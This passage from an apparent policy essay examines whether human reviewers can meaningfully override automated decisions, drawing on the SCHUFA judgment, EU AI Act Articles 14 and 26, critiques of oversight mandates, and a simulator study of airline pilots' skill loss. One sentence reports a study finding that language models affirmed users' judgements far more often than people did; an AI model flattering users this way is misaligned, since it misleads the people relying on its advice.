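The judgment matters for override because the rule can apply even to lenders that are formally free to reject a score, depending on how they use it in practice. However, the Court did not say how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the rule to apply. It could cover a lender whose staff follow an accurate score after careful thought, as well as one whose staff never check it. Lenders that wanted to avoid the rule could give staff the time and information to decide independently, or they could reverse a few refusals for appearances.

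The judgment's meaning is less clear for a bank that uses its own software, since part of the Court's reasoning concerned a score passing from one company to another. In that case, the dispute is more likely to be over whether the loan officer does enough to stop the decision from being solely automated. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), an opinion article, notes that regulators expect the reviewer to have the power to reverse the decision and to know enough to assess everything that bears on it, and that they do not accept a token review. The loan officer's signature might not meet that standard.

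The remedy of human intervention has the same weakness as the original review. It does little for an applicant if the person who intervenes can no longer judge the application.

### Objections to oversight duties

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he reasons that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security. An agency can defend a controversial algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software's vendor can blame that person. Green proposes that agencies be required to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm.

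The AI Act avoids part of this problem because its duties fall on providers and deployers. The law does not make the loan officer answer for a badly designed system, and human oversight is only one of several requirements. But the bank could still blame her internally. Articles 14 and 26 do not require the bank to show, before it starts using the software, that its officers can catch the software's mistakes. Green wants a requirement close to this one, and the World Economic Forum article similarly proposes that rules require a demonstrated ability to override.

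In the talk abstract *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) rejects human oversight as a general prescription. He argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore AI advice when it would help them most. In his view, decision-makers who recognise this weakness should commit in advance to following the AI, as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast.

Such a commitment would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that overseers be able to reject the output in any particular situation. It could still make sense for a narrow task on which people have repeatedly done worse than the AI. But someone would have to decide when to end it, for instance because the software had changed or a new kind of applicant had appeared. An organisation that stopped allowing overrides in individual cases would still need a few people who could judge the system as a whole.

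Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, objects that Article 14 treats oversight as a matter between an AI system and the person assigned to watch it. In her view, oversight depends more on relationships among people. Professionals develop their expertise partly by consulting and arguing with each other, so someone who works alone reviewing AI output may lose that expertise even with daily practice. Reviewers also need contact with the people their decisions affect and with the developers, who can correct faults at the source.

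This explains some cases better than the wording of Article 14 does. NaviHealth's case managers had relevant training and some authority, but their supervisors discouraged disagreement and they did not always find out what happened to patients. The loan officer lost the colleagues she might have asked about a doubtful refusal.

Banks also predicts that AI will make professionals consult each other less, but the evidence is indirect. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. This makes it plausible that a doctor would rather ask a chatbot than a critical colleague, but it does not show that doctors have started to. Good working relationships are also hard to require by law. A regulator could check whether reviewers have time to discuss cases and learn the results of appeals, but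 would find it harder to check whether they feel able to disagree.

### Which skills airline pilots kept

Airline pilots are a useful comparison because automation has done much of their routine flying for decades. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, and all said they had received considerable training in flying without automation earlier in their lives.

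Few of the pilots still practised flying without automation. Eleven sometimes turned off the autopilot but kept the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two turned off both. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight management computer, which follows a route the pilots have entered in advance.

The pilots' physical skills had held up fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed from the assigned speed by more than 10 knots in 15% of assignments when flying without the autopilot or flight director, and in 8% on autopilot. The way they flew made no statistically significant difference in that phase. They had more trouble controlling speed after an abandoned landing, when a lot happens quickly.

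The pilots did much worse at navigation, although 15 of the 16 could still tune the radio equipment and fly to a beacon. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what they had to do next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

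The researchers also secretly disabled the warning system and introduced three instrument faults.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

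Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many could not work out what it was soon enough. When the airspeed reading was false, half of them set off the stall warning at least four times. Someone reviewing an AI's recommendation can face the same difficulty, because she may sense that it is wrong but has to work out what is wrong before she can justify an override.

Casner and colleagues found that pilots whose thoughts wandered more from the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Pilots may have lost their navigation skill because they stopped following what the computer was doing, though easily distracted pilots might have done worse even if they had never used automation.

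The experiment has other limitations. The researchers had not tested the same pilots before they began using automation, so they inferred the loss of skill from past training. The copilot followed orders but gave no advice, which made the task harder than on a real flight. The results do fit a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their physical skills but became significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight. Overriding an AI recommendation depends mostly on mental skills like these, which faded in both studies.

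### Practice and what it has to cover

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has since issued guidance on the problem. Werfelman (2022), in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, reported that a draft suggested more opportunities for manual flying and cited persistent "vulnerabilities" in how crews managed automation. The final version, the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers manual flying, monitoring and the management of automated systems. It is an advisory circular, so it recommends practices to airlines and training centres but doesn't make them compulsory, although the FAA links it to compulsory training requirements.

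The World Economic Forum article proposes that professionals practise without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. The comparison is sensible, but the pilots in the simulator study had practised less than the article suggests. Casner and colleagues also think flying by hand while following the flight director probably does not keep pilots good at reading their instruments. A loan officer's practice would have a similar flaw if the software still summarised the accounts and highlighted the worrying figures for her.

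Practice also has to include unfamiliar problems. The seven pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots had trained on only a few familiar failures, but with so few pilots the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from practice.

US rules limit how long pilots can go without practice. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot may go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in conditions where she can navigate by sight. For flying by instruments, which demands more mental work, the limit is six months. The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not say how recently they must have used their skills.

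A rule requiring regular practice helps only if it counts work done without the computer. The pilots in the study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, yet none had kept up their navigation without the computer. A rule that loan officers must handle 100 files a year would achieve little if they could approve the software's recommendation on every one.

### Why aviation is an easier case

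Simulators let pilots practise an engine failure safely, and examiners can check their performance because there is usually broad agreement about what a pilot should do. A simulated bail hearing can test whether a judge notices a false statement in a file, but it can't test the decision to detain in the same way, because people disagree about how much risk justifies detention.

Airline pilots must also pass regular checks to keep flying, and in the United States they can report safety problems confidentially to a programme run by NASA. Confidentiality makes it safer for pilots to admit mistakes, which others can then learn from. A naviHealth case manager who thought a patient had been sent home too early because of a forecast would have needed a similar way to report it without going through her supervisor.

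Aviation also has an unusually clear fallback. If the autopilot fails, two trained pilots are already in the cockpit with working controls, and a crash would endanger them too. In contrast, a bank whose software fails may have nobody ready to take over, and its managers may never learn which refusals were wrong.

Even with these advantages, experienced pilots lost track of where they were. Pilots in the study had also learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce that early training. A programmer or doctor who has used AI from the start may have much less skill to maintain.

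### What each measure protects

| Measure | Expertise | Fallback | Institutional room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Information about the system, but no practice | A way to stop the system, but no way to work without it | The technical means to override, but no time or protection |
| Article 26 | Competence and training, with no set test | A duty to suspend a dangerous system, but no substitute | Authority and support, without details |
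| SCHUFA judgment | Untouched | Untouched | A reason for lenders to let staff depart from a score |
| Practice without automation | Maintained, if it covers judgement and unfamiliar faults | Partly maintained, because people can take over | Untouched |
| Regular checks | Tested | Tested only if the check covers working without automation | Little affected |
| Confidential reporting | Improved by learning from mistakes | Untouched | Protection for people who report a problem |

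### The costs of keeping people able to override

Practicing without AI slows work. Suppose a loan officer handles 20 applications a day with AI and 6 without it, and works without it one day in ten. Over ten days she handles 186 applications instead of 200, so the bank needs about 7.5% more officers to handle the same number.

Practising without the software may also harm customers. If each officer gets 10% of decisions wrong without the software and 5% with it, a bank with 20 officers would make about 156 extra mistakes a year on practice days. The bank could avoid most of these mistakes by having the software check each decision before it took effect and sending disagreements to a colleague. Officers could also practise on old files, which would put no applicant at risk but would take paid time and produce no new loans.

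Spare staff are expensive if they do nothing until the software fails. Airlines avoid some of this waste because both pilots work on every flight. A bank could similarly give its most skilled officers the difficult applications all year and have them lead the manual work during an outage. They could not handle the normal volume, so the bank would have to decide in advance which customers could wait.

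Checking every decision causes delay, and catching each error takes more review time as the AI improves. Suppose a bank's reviewers spend ten minutes on each decision and catch half of the AI's errors without spoiling any correct decisions. If ten decisions in 1,000 are wrong, preventing each error takes about 33 hours of review. If only one in 1,000 is wrong, it takes about 333 hours. That could be worthwhile before an arrest or an operation, but hardly for a small overdraft. Article 14 allows for this by requiring oversight in proportion to the risk, and a bank could review every large loan and a random sample of the rest.

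There is little evidence about what these measures cost real organisations. In its reasons for amending the AI Act, the EU mentions the cost to companies, particularly smaller ones, of complying with the law, but does not estimate the cost of practice, spare staff or slower decisions.

A legal minimum for staff practice, like the limits on how long pilots can go without flying, would apply to every company, so competitors would find it harder to undercut one that pays for the practice. The rule would still be harder on a small bank, which might have only one loan officer and nobody to cover for her while she practised.
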